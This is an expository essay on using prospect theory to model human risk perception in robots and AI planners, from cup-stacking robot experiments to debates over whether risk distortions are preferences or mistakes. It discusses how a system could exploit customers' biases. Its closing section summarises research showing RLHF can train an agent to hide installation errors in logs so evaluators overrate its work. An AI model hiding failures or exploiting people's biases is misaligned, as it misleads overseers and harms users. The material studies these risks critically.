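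Most people chose to stop in every condition. This was the better choice when the light would probably turn red. When the chance of a red light was 5%, accelerating cost only $25 on average, less than the late fine, so stopping had the lower expected reward. In questions where one option was far better, 93% of participants' choices were optimal, so they weren't answering carelessly.

Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to these answers and compared the predicted shares of people stopping and accelerating with the actual shares. They measured the difference by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is lower when the prediction is closer. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7, compared with −3.3 for the noisily rational model. All the advantage came from the questions with a 5% risk. The two models did about equally well where people chose optimally.

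The second task was to stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time. In an online survey, 50 people watched five videos of each kind of tower, and the unstable tower stood in one of its five. They strongly preferred the stable tower. The risk-aware model scored −8.7, and the noisily rational model scored −1.3.

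Ten people from Stanford then built towers with the real robot. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower while the robot used the noisily rational model and one while it used the risk-aware model. People chose the stable tower in 75% of these trials. The noisily rational robot predicted the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup its partner wanted and then had to change course. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and rated the work as more efficient. They also slightly preferred it, but that difference was not significant at the 5% level. The robot's arm also travelled a shorter distance, which Kwon and colleagues treat as a measure of safety. They report this difference as significant, but their test statistic (2.24, with 9 degrees of freedom) gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.052.

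The robot helped build a tower worth 20 points when the alternative was worth 21 on average. This is consistent with an undistorted objective, because the person had already decided which tower to build, and getting in her way would not have earned the extra point. If the robot had been choosing the tower for her, predicting her choice would not have been enough to determine which one it should pick. Predicting distortions without adopting them is therefore most useful when the person makes the risky decision and the machine works around it.

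### How much of the success is due to prospect theory?

The laboratory study shows that robots benefit from predicting caution where people are cautious. It is weaker evidence for CPT, because a robot that only counted which tower most people built would have made the same prediction.

Both surveys scored the models on the choices used to fit them, which favours the model with more parameters. The online tower survey gave the models only one number to fit, the share of people who chose the stable tower, and CPT can match almost any share. The noisily rational model could predict at most an even split. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post about the research, people preferred the stable tower 84% of the time in preliminary studies. If the share in the survey was similar, tossing a coin would have scored about −1.4, almost the same as the noisily rational model.

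Kwon and colleagues present it as a strength that their risk-aware model could also fit simulated drivers who were increasingly likely to run a light that would probably turn red. But a model that fits both cautious and reckless drivers would have fitted whatever the participants did, so its good fit is weak evidence for the theory. The very small p-values in the surveys don't strengthen the case either. They seem to be based on the 30 sets of parameters that the researchers sampled, not on the number of people, because the test for the 50 participants in the tower survey has 29 degrees of freedom.

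A harder test is to use the 1992 median parameters without fitting any, and CPT then makes the wrong prediction for the towers. It gives the 20% chance a weight of 0.261, so the unstable tower is worth 0.261 × 105^0.88 ≈ 15.7, and the stable one is worth 20^0.88 ≈ 14.0. The exponent would have to fall from 0.88 to about 0.81 before the stable tower had the higher value. The error comes from the probability weighting. With the same value function and an unweighted 20%, the unstable tower is worth 12.0, so a noisily rational model with a cautious utility function would have predicted the majority's choice. Kwon and colleagues did not include such a model in their comparison.

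Some of the caution may also have come from mistaken beliefs about the odds. In the laboratory, people learned how often the towers fell by building them. Someone who tried the unstable tower five times had a 33% chance of never seeing it stand, and could reasonably have concluded that it was worthless.

The paper's appendix contains a better test, which scored the models on choices they had not been fitted to. Seventeen people played two maze games with a two-minute limit. Each player could see two versions of the maze and knew there was a 95% chance she was in the first and a 5% chance she was in the second. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each person's route through one game and used them to predict her route through the other. The risk-aware model predicted better overall (p < 0.05).

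The second game also included choices for which CPT and simple caution predict different decisions. The table's third column uses the 1992 medians and treats each choice in isolation.

| Choice | Higher expected reward | CPT with 1992 medians | What most people chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points, or a 20% chance of 105 | gamble | gamble | 20 points |
| 2 points, or a 5% chance of 25 | 2 points | gamble | gamble (12 of 17) |
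| 0.9 points with a 5% chance of 0.1 more, or 1.6 points with a 5% chance of losing 10 | second option | first option | first option (15 of 17) |
| Late fine, or a 5% chance of a $500 ticket | risk the ticket | late fine, if it is below $41 | late fine |

CPT predicts both maze choices correctly without any fitting. A uniformly cautious utility function can't explain why people gave up 2 certain points for a 5% chance of 25, but overweighting small probabilities can. So CPT seems more useful to a robot when risks are rare than when they are moderate, although seventeen people are too few to be confident of this.

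### Better predictors

CPT had an advantage in the maze because it could carry over from one set of choices to another. More flexible models can fit people better if they have enough data. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition to predict how often people would choose one gamble over another. When there were only 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models designed by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning, and the winner combined several known rules of thumb. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better than the psychological theories. With more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network did better than all of these models.

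*Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) treats the performance of networks trained directly on human choices as a possible upper limit on how much of people's behaviour any model can explain. But a robot designer will rarely have thousands of observations of people facing the relevant risk, and Ho and Griffiths warn that a network trained on one kind of decision may fail on a related one and that its predictions are often hard to interpret. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) proposes a compromise in which a model first learns a psychological theory's predictions and then corrects them with human data.

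Prospect theory may therefore remain a component of better models. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained language models to reason in writing before predicting people's choices between gambles. The reasoning mentioned prospect theory in 113 problems and expected utility theory in 19. The models may have picked up these terms from textbooks, so the counts show which ideas the models used but aren't independent evidence about how people think. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how well prospect theory describes human choice, and treats its own parameter estimates as a summary of behaviour, not a cause of it.

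A model that predicts average behaviour well can still be wrong about a particular person. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ran a pilot study in which people reached for a target while physically attached to a robot. The robot either helped or disturbed them, with probabilities between 10% and 90%. The probability people perceived could differ from the true one, and their responses varied widely from person to person. For the car at the yellow light, these differences matter more than the average, because a correct prediction that most drivers will stop does not make it safe to turn in front of one who won't.

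### People who react to the machine

A robot's partner may also change her behaviour because of what the robot does. Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues studied this before Kwon and colleagues did, in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*. Sixty people competed against a robot arm at counting letters and moving blocks, over ten two-minute rounds. Each round's winner received a prize of between $0.10 and $3.80. The person had a 50% chance of winning if the scores were equal, and each point of difference changed that chance by one percentage point.

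If people care only about the average prize and the effort, the robot's speed should make no difference, because one more point always adds the same 1% chance. Loss aversion changes this if people measure the result against what they expected. For a prize v and a probability p of winning, the theory that Kshirsagar and colleagues tested makes the chance of winning worth

$$pv+p(1-p)v-\lambda p(1-p)v$$

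The second term is the pleasure of winning when one might have lost, and the third is the disappointment of losing when one might have won. With λ at 2, an extra percentage point is worth 0.6 times its face value when p is 30% and 1.2 times when p is 60%. People should therefore put in less effort against a fast robot, and the effect should be larger when the prize is larger.

People slowed down slightly when competing with a faster robot. Raising the robot's score from 5 to 45 lowered the average person's score by 1.72 points, or 8.4% (p = 0.002). The size of the prize had no detectable effect on effort, and a larger prize did not make people more discouraged by the robot's score. If people were loss averse over money, a larger prize should have done both, so the result only weakly supports the theory. Kshirsagar and colleagues suggest that people may have cared about winning itself, whatever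 the prize. They also found that people liked a faster robot less and rated their own ability lower when competing with it. A robot that models its partner as a fixed set of attitudes to risk would miss these reactions.

In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) used simulations to examine what happens when both sides adapt. They paired agents that learned to maximise average reward with agents that represented humans using cumulative prospect theory (CPT). The pairs played seven simple games for 50,000 rounds, either with no memory or remembering the last two rounds. One kind of CPT agent learned by trial and error. Another, the "aware" agent, knew the payoffs and assumed its opponent would make the best reply to whatever it did.

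In Battle of the Sexes, two players each prefer a different meeting place. A player gets 3 for meeting at her favourite, 2 for meeting at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. In the version without memory, the learning CPT agent often ended up giving way to the reward maximiser about 90% of the time and going to its own favourite alone the other 10%, which earned both players nothing. Waldner and colleagues attribute this to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that the payoffs were so far from the agent's reference point that the difference between them looked small.

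In Chicken, the worst outcome is a crash, which happens when neither driver swerves. Two aware agents crashed in every round because each drove straight on, assuming that the other would respond by swerving. Prospect theory did not cause these crashes. The aware agents don't weight probabilities, and the CPT value function never reverses the order of two certain payoffs, so reward maximisers that reasoned the same way would also have crashed.

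Across the games, the reward maximisers had no clear advantage over the learning CPT agents, and did worse in the memoryless version of Matching Pennies. Waldner and colleagues say their model is not meant to predict how humans and AI systems will behave, and no humans took part. Their reward maximisers also had no model of the opponent's distortions, so the simulations can't show how much an agent could gain by using one.

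### Predicting a distortion in order to exploit it

An accurate model of how someone misjudges risk can also be used against her. A person who fits the 1992 medians and faces a 5% chance of losing $500 has an expected loss of $25, but she would pay up to about $41 to avoid the risk. A sales system that predicts this can charge her $40 for insurance and keep $15 on average. A better model of her perception lets the system set a price closer to her limit.

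Researchers have also studied how to use such predictions deliberately. *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2019) uses prospect theory to work out how a defender could distribute limited resources so that a human adversary expects more than he will get. The method is meant for defence and was tested only in simulation, but a company could use the same kind of prediction on its customers. An undistorted objective does not prevent this, because the expected reward being maximised may be the company's own, as it is for the insurance seller.

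Exploitation may have limits, and one reason Azaria gives in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* is that people adapt. If autonomous cars always stop for anyone who seems about to cross a motorway, people may start crossing motorways, and children may make the cars stop for fun. An agent that treats human behaviour as fixed will therefore overestimate how well its plans will work. Adaptation gives some protection to people who deal with a system repeatedly and can see the results, but not much to someone who buys insurance once and never learns the odds.

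A system could exploit people's distortions even if its designers refused to model them. Azaria points out that many learning systems treat the human as part of the environment and learn which actions earn reward. Such a system could discover that frightened customers buy more insurance without modelling why. An auditor can at least inspect an explicit model. Poole and Mackworth add that people should have a say in the values a system uses, or at least know whose values they are.

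Azaria's own proposal is to change the objective. The agent would maximise a weighted sum of its own utility and the human's:

$$\beta\,u(A)+(1-\beta)\,u(H)$$

where β lies between 0 and 1. In the insurance example, the sale moves $15 on average from the customer to the seller. If both utilities are expected money, the system makes the sale only if β is above one half. But Azaria offers the formula mainly as a way for the agent to do better for itself, given that people adapt and may return favours. He therefore suggests that an agent with a more accurate model of the human can afford to be more selfish. On that rule, the customer's protection would weaken as the system's predictions improved, so a designer who wants to protect her has to set β for her sake and keep it there.

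The designer must also decide what u(H) measures. If it measures the customer's expected money, the sale costs her $15. If it measures her perceived utility, she gains by paying $40 to remove a risk she would have paid $41 to avoid, and the system will sell her the insurance whatever the value of β. The formula protects her from exploitation only if the extra money she is willing to pay reflects a mistake.

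## Whether distortions of risk are preferences or mistakes

The customer who pays $40 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $500 is either buying something she values or overpaying by $15. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) predicts what she will pay, but its prediction is consistent with both descriptions. The theory attributes the high price to her overweighting of the 5% chance. If she weighted that chance at exactly 5% and the rest of the model stayed the same, the most she would pay would fall from about $41 to about $17, less than her expected loss of $25. Loss aversion doesn't affect the price, because the premium and the $500 are both losses. The dispute is therefore about probability weighting, and someone who regards loss aversion as a genuine preference can still think she is making a mistake.

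Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, call a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's objectives and optimised perfectly would choose something else. People can misunderstand their options, fail to find the best one, or judge the options by the wrong standard. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove that someone used the wrong standard. If the customer knows the odds and the sums and still wants the insurance, no further fact shows that she should want something else. A designer who wants to remove her probability weights needs evidence that she misunderstood or miscalculated, or a philosophical argument that nobody should weigh risks as she does.

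### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test case for such arguments in the early 1950s. A person will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. She chooses between options A and B, and then, separately, between options C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
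| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. They would rather be sure of a million than accept a 1% chance of nothing, but when they will probably win nothing anyway, they go for the larger prize.

This combination violates the sure-thing principle, a close relative of the independence axiom. Under this principle, an event in which two options have the same result should not affect the choice between them. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B the same as D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

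Leonard Savage, the statistician who made the principle an axiom, admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that he had first made the same pair of choices in a version of the problem. After setting the options out ticket by ticket, he decided that his second choice was an error and reversed it. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. In his view, a person can care about how secure her position is as a whole, which she can't see by looking at the tickets one at a time. Tickets 12 to 100 matter for him because they determine whether ticket 1 is the only one that keeps a win from being certain or one of many that win nothing.

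A curved utility function can never produce A and D together, so it is not at issue here. It also gives a poor account of caution over small stakes. Matthew Rabin calculated in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, at every level of wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so a dislike of small bets must have some other source. A designer who fitted a utility curve to a client's choices over a few dollars and then used it to manage the client's pension would be far too cautious.

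### Buchak's case for weighting the worst outcomes

Lara Buchak (2013), in *Risk and Rationality*, defends the Allais choices with a formula that she calls risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble X with outcomes ordered from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, it is

$$\text{REU}(X)=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(X\ge x_i)\big)\,\big[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big]$$

The person starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is sure to do at least that well. She then adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of the better of two outcomes gets a weight of only a quarter, and the worse outcome gets three quarters.

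Suppose someone has this squared function, and her utility is the square root of money in millions. She values A at 1 and B at 0.992, so she chooses A, the certain million. She values C at 0.012 and D at 0.022, so she chooses D. Allais defended both choices.

Buchak argues that to pursue her goals sensibly, a person has to decide how much she values each outcome, how likely each action is to bring it about, and how much a good worst case matters compared with a good best case. Under expected utility theory, she can set her own values for outcomes but not the relative importance of the worst and best cases, and Buchak sees no reason for this restriction. The function r is not a belief, since a person with r(p) = p² still knows that an even chance has a probability of 0.5.

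For gains, this is the formula of cumulative prospect theory with r in place of the weighting function, but Buchak's theory gives only limited support to perceived utility. The squared function reduces the weight of every improvement, while the 1992 curve gives extra weight to small chances of a large prize. With the same square-root utility, the 1992 weights put B at 1.14, above the certain million. Buchak's theory allows that curve, since r can be any function that goes from 0 to 1 without falling. But caution about the worst case doesn't explain why anyone would pay extra for lottery tickets as well as for insurance. Her theory also has no reference point, so it does not support treating the same final outcome differently because it feels like a loss.

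A standard reply is that Buchak's agents sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose the person above could find out, before choosing between A and B, whether her ticket is 11 or lower. If it is, she faces a choice between a sure million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and by her formula she now prefers the gamble (1.85 against 1). If her ticket is higher, she gets a million whatever she chooses. Finding out therefore has the same effect as choosing B, which she likes less than A. Unless she can bind herself to A in advance, she should pay up to about $15,000 not to be told. Buchak accepts that her theory can recommend refusing free evidence, and argues that this may be reasonable because evidence can lead a person to the worse option. A planner using Buchak's formula would have the same difficulty as the CPT planner that abandons its plan halfway.

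Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg (2017) raise a different objection in *Risk Writ Large*. Buchak's theory is about complete outcomes, meaning how a whole life turns out, but the Allais table treats each payment as a final outcome. Someone who wins nothing still has an uncertain life ahead of her. They argue that when this uncertainty is included in one natural way, Buchak's model yields risk-seeking choices in the Allais gambles instead of cautious ones. A planner therefore cannot simply apply r to one investment at a time.

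In *Risk, Rationality and Expected Utility Theory* (2015), Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can, if the description of an outcome includes the risk someone took to get there. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is then a different and worse outcome than winning nothing on a long shot. A designer who does this keeps the undistorted probabilities and gives the planner a fuller description of what the client cares about. But almost any choice can be made consistent with expected utility in this way, so the designer needs independent evidence that the client would feel the difference.

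### Whether anyone has to maximise expected utility

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject expected utility as a standard for people and for AI systems. They argue that an agent can be rational without maximising it, and that maximising it is not enough, because expected utility theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly dispute the assumption that a person can rank everything on one scale. A client might be unable to rank a well-paid job abroad against a modest one near her parents. If she were indifferent between them, an extra $100 a year for the job abroad would make her prefer it, but it doesn't. Her preferences therefore violate the completeness axiom. The traditional objection is that others could exploit her. She might swap the job abroad with the extra $100 for the job near her parents,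 and then swap that for the job abroad without the $100. But she can prevent this without a utility function by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose building AI systems whose preferences, like hers, are only locally coherent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list loss aversion and the misjudgment of high and low probabilities among people's systematic departures from optimal behaviour. They recommend richer models so that machines can infer people's values despite these distortions, not so that machines can copy them. They also think a system should meet the standards of its role, as negotiated by the people it affects, rather than match its user's preferences, even when those are known. A good insurance adviser, for instance, would tell the customer how far the price exceeds her expected loss, and would sell her the policy if she still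 wanted it. Neither maximising her perceived utility nor maximising her expected money would lead the adviser to do both.

### Whether people correct themselves

If Savage was right, people should change their choices once they see the conflict with the axiom. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They had 29 people make the Allais choices, showed them a written argument against their position, and let them reconsider. Most kept their original choices, and violations were no less common afterwards. In a second experiment, people read the arguments on both sides before choosing, and many still violated the axiom.

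Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for the axioms in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They described each axiom as a rule and asked people, with money at stake, which rules they wanted their decisions to follow. Most people wanted the axioms, and few wanted the control rules that stated the opposite. The participants then chose between lotteries. Whenever their choices broke a rule they had selected, they could change the choices, give up the rule or leave the conflict as it was. Many changed their choices to fit the rule, which was more common than giving it up.

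Slovic and Tversky presented people with a choice they had already made and a case against it, which gave them something to defend, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people to commit to an abstract rule. Abstract rules sound attractive until their drawbacks appear, but Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants saw those drawbacks when they revised, and many still kept the rule. A planner that reproduced these people's original choices would override their considered judgment. A planner would also override a considered judgment if it corrected the choices of someone who had seen the conflict and kept them. The evidence points towards asking each client instead of adopting one policy for all of them, at least when the stakes justify the client's time.

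### The same patterns without any risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for mistakes without relying on people to reconsider their choices. He showed participants sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 holding $25 and 10 holding nothing, and asked what each set was worth to them. In one version, the set was a lottery that paid the contents of a randomly chosen box. In the other, called a mirror, it paid the average of all 100 boxes, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Since a mirror involves no risk, valuing it at any other amount loses money.

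The main experiment had 184 participants, and 673 people took part across all versions. Participants overvalued both mirrors and lotteries when few boxes held a prize and undervalued both when most did, with the reverse pattern for losses. On average, this fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion about 80% as strong. People who deviated more in one task tended to deviate more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. A pure taste for or against risk would produce these patterns with lotteries but not with mirrors, and only 14% of participants showed that combination.

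Oprea concludes that these distortions of risk are largely errors people make because complicated objects are hard to value, and that welfare analysis should not accommodate them. He also found that replacing the list of choices with another way of eliciting values changed people's answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. If that is right, a planner built on measured perceptions would partly reproduce the effects of the measurement method.

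Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attribute the similar valuations of lotteries and mirrors to participants' confusion. In their re-analysis, 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and this group drove the similarity. Among the remaining 25%, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn adds that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. For example, some valued a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance.

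Confusion can even produce the same pattern as probability weighting. A 10% share of $25 is worth $2.50, near the bottom of the range of possible answers, so someone who answers at random will usually give too high a value. They will usually give too low a value for a 90% share, because the correct answer is near the top of the range.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result depends on using medians. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the average valuation of a mirror still deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts in all ten relevant tasks, and about three quarters of all deviations went that way. He also says that the comprehension questions were meant to train people, and that error rates fell as people worked through them. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, he denies having rejected prospect theory, which he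 regards as a description of behaviour whose causes are open to debate.

Both accounts of the careful participants can be true, since most of them valued mirrors correctly and the rest erred mainly in one direction. But random answering would also produce errors in that direction, so the direction alone is not enough to conclude that a shared distortion caused them.

### A larger test

Bernheim and colleagues ran experiments with more than 4,000 people to find out why risky and riskless choices look alike. People chose between a smaller, safer payment and a larger, riskier one. The safer option had the higher average in half the tasks, so choosing it more than 50% of the time indicated caution. The researchers also measured the common ratio effect, the shift towards the riskier option when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. In the riskless versions, people faced a calculation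 instead of a gamble.

In the main experiment, some people filled in a table of possible payments before each decision, which showed whether they understood the decision. In 12% of the riskless tasks, they described a certain payment as a risky one. The two patterns were strong in the tasks where they made this mistake and weak in the others.

Another experiment with 1,200 people used the same pictures for risky and riskless tasks, as Oprea had, and gave similar results. The table shows results from the first block of tasks, split by whether people had answered the comprehension questions correctly.

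| Participants | Chose the safe option, risky | Common ratio effect, risky | Chose the "safe" option, riskless | Common ratio effect, riskless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comprehension errors | 81% | 16 points | 49% | 0 points |
| Some errors | 75% | 10 points | 58% | 4 points |

People who understood the instructions showed neither pattern when there was no risk, but clearly showed both when there was. In the risky tasks, they were slightly more cautious than people who made comprehension errors. Oprea has suggested that these errors merely identify careless people who take the same shortcuts everywhere, but if that were so, people without errors should have been less cautious in the risky tasks too.

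This weakens the case that probability weighting is a mistake, but it doesn't prove that it is a preference. The tables of payments missed about a quarter of the objectively wrong choices in riskless tasks, so errors in risky tasks may also have gone undetected. Asking people how confident they feel doesn't help much either, because although they were less confident when they chose the riskier option, the most common explanation was that it might turn out badly, not that they had chosen badly. The experiments also involved only gains, so they didn't test loss aversion or the overweighting of a small chance of loss that makes the insurance customer pay $41.

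Peter Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, thinks Oprea's conclusion was already known. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based prospect theory on general principles of perception that also apply without risk. Wakker considers the distortions irrational. A method he published with Bleichrodt and Pinto in 2001 uses prospect theory to remove the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion from people's observed choices, and treats what remains as their true preferences.

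That correction has to be complete. If a designer removed only the probability weights from the insurance customer's model, the system would not insure her even at $20, which is less than her expected loss, because the 1992 value function is risk-seeking when every outcome is a loss. This risk-seeking comes from the reference point, a separate distortion, and the designer also has to judge whether that is a preference or a mistake. If it is a mistake, the natural replacement would be a utility function for her final wealth.

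### What people choose and what they later feel

Axioms cannot settle the question loss aversion raises of whether losses really are worse for people than equal gains are good. Daniel Kahneman distinguished the utility that guides a choice from the utility a person later experiences. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), he, Wakker and Rakesh Sarin called these decision utility and experienced utility. They proposed measuring experienced utility by adding up how good or bad each moment feels, and distinguished this total from how good or bad the whole episode seems in memory.

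These measures can disagree. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men hold one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for a minute. In another trial, the men did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C, still unpleasant but less so. When the men were asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more.

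People tend to choose the long trial because their memory of discomfort depends mostly on the worst and last moments, and very little on duration. Suppose the discomfort is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and falls steadily to 6 over the extra half-minute. The total, in points times minutes, is 8 for the short trial and 11.5 for the long one. The average of the peak and the end is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one. A planner that minimised total discomfort would pick the short trial, while one that minimised remembered discomfort or followed people's choices would pick the long one.

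Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman found a similar effect in a 2003 trial of 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which prolonged the procedure but made its last moments less painful. These patients remembered it as less unpleasant, with an average rating of 4.4 against 4.9, and were somewhat more likely to come back for another examination. A planner that counts only momentary discomfort would omit the extra minutes. But if a better memory brings patients back for screening, that benefit may be worth a little more discomfort, and the planner should count it too.

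A planner that maximises experienced utility has no reason to use prospect theory's weighting function, since people live through bad outcomes, like the commuter's slow mornings, only as often as they happen. But it should count the worry that people feel while they wait, because worry is itself an experience. If the insurance customer would otherwise lie awake, the policy may well be worth $40 to her.

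Loss aversion would count as a preference rather than a mistake to the extent that losses actually affect people more than equal gains do. *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (Kermer et al., 2006) found that people expected a small gambling loss to affect them more than a gain of similar size, but that the loss hurt less than they had predicted. On that evidence, a planner that used people's loss aversion in full would protect them too much. But losing a few dollars in a laboratory is a poor guide to losing a home, which has consequences that last for years. Since the three measures differ, a designer who says that a planner maximises "utility" has to specify which one it is.

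### Human reward as a target

Patrick Butlin (2021), in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, asks a broader version of this question. People value things by choosing them, wanting them, judging them to be good and taking pleasure in them, so a system built to learn human values has to know which of these to learn. Butlin considers the human reward function, a person's innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning (as distinct from the numerical reward in a planning problem). Food and some social contact have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. People learn to value books and particular friends because of how these relate to the innate rewards.

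A person's reward function is an attractive target because it is more fundamental than her choices, which also depend on her circumstances, what she has learned and how she perceives risk. The reward function assigns values to what happens to her, so a planner that adopted it could combine those values with undistorted probabilities.

Butlin asks whether a high-reward life would be good for the person living it. Such a life would probably contain plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might lack knowledge and achievement, which many philosophers count as part of a good life. But psychologists have found that people are motivated to learn and explore as ends in themselves, and if progress in learning is itself rewarding, a high-reward life would include some of these goods too.

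His doubts are more serious. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, rewards reach the agent from outside, but a human brain has to generate its own reward signals from what it perceives. If those signals are what counts, directly stimulating the brain could produce a high-reward life, which most people would not want a planner to arrange for them. People also seem to use several learning systems, which may have different reward functions, and the theory may not describe human learning well. If people have no single reward function, a designer has to rely on their choices and their reports of how they feel when deciding which distortions to correct.

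## When people misjudge what the system has done

A designer who relies on people's choices and reports assumes that they know what happened. Someone can judge outcomes well and weigh known risks accurately, yet still approve of a bad result because she is mistaken about what it was. If the client misreads her bank statement and believes a losing gamble won, she is as satisfied as if it had. A planner that maximises her satisfaction therefore scores as highly for a misleading statement as for a real $130.

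### Hidden errors in a log file

Lang, Foote and colleagues gave an early formal account of this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of runs, a program fits a reward function to their answers, and training then looks for a policy that maximises that reward. The usual theory assumes that the evaluator sees everything that happened, but in their version she sees only part of it, such as a log file, and infers the rest.

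Let G(s) be the true total reward of a run s, and O(s) what the evaluator sees of it. Her belief B(s′|O(s)) is the probability she gives to each run s′ that could lie behind what she saw. The run then appears to her to be worth

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

She compares runs as the noisily rational model predicts, but by G_obs instead of G. The learning program treats her answers as comparisons of true reward, so it learns G_obs, up to a constant, and training maximises the average of G_obs. Even unlimited comparisons would not correct this, which distinguishes the problem from a search that exploits errors in a learned reward.

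In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install a package called CUDA. Working drivers are worth 1 and a working CUDA adds 10, but a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can attach an instruction that discards error messages. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 1 more than an open one. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a success appears in the log either way. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (a total of −5) and that it never tried (a total of 1), so she values the run at −2. An open failure has a total of −4, so hiding it raises her estimate by 2 points while lowering the actual value by 1.

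| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average reward | Average reward as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training selects the policy that discards errors, even though the evaluator already believes a silent log has a one in two chance of hiding a failure. She would have to put that chance above five in six before training favoured open logging. Her estimate may have been accurate at first, but training changes the policy, and under the new one every silent log hides a failure. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between apparent and true reward would disappear if she knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, a condition they call unrealistic.

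### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues split the evaluator's error into two parts, one for runs she rates too highly and one for runs she rates too low:

$$E^{+}(s)=\max\big(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^{-}(s)=\max\big(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

The first is the overestimation error and the second is the underestimation error. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent reward are both higher. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true reward are both lower. In the table, discarding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, so it counts as deceptive inflation. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

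Overjustification occurs when the evaluator is too suspicious. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The agent should install only the drivers, which earns a reward of 1, but she estimates that reward at −4.4. Trying CUDA without hiding errors earns −2.5 on average, and her estimate matches, so training selects it. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows her that it hid nothing. Telling evaluators to assume the worst is therefore not a safe remedy.

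Lang and colleagues prove that if training on apparent reward picks a policy that isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then at least one of the two faults must occur. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. For any policy, average apparent reward minus average true reward equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The selected policy has more apparent reward and less true reward than the best one, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have more overestimation than the best policy, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both. The result also covers DPO, even though DPO fits no separate reward function.

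Their model leaves out a more direct danger, which is that the agent could tell the evaluator things went well when they didn't. The agent can't do this in the model because what she sees depends only on the state of the environment. But a system that manages her savings and also writes the quarterly report could.

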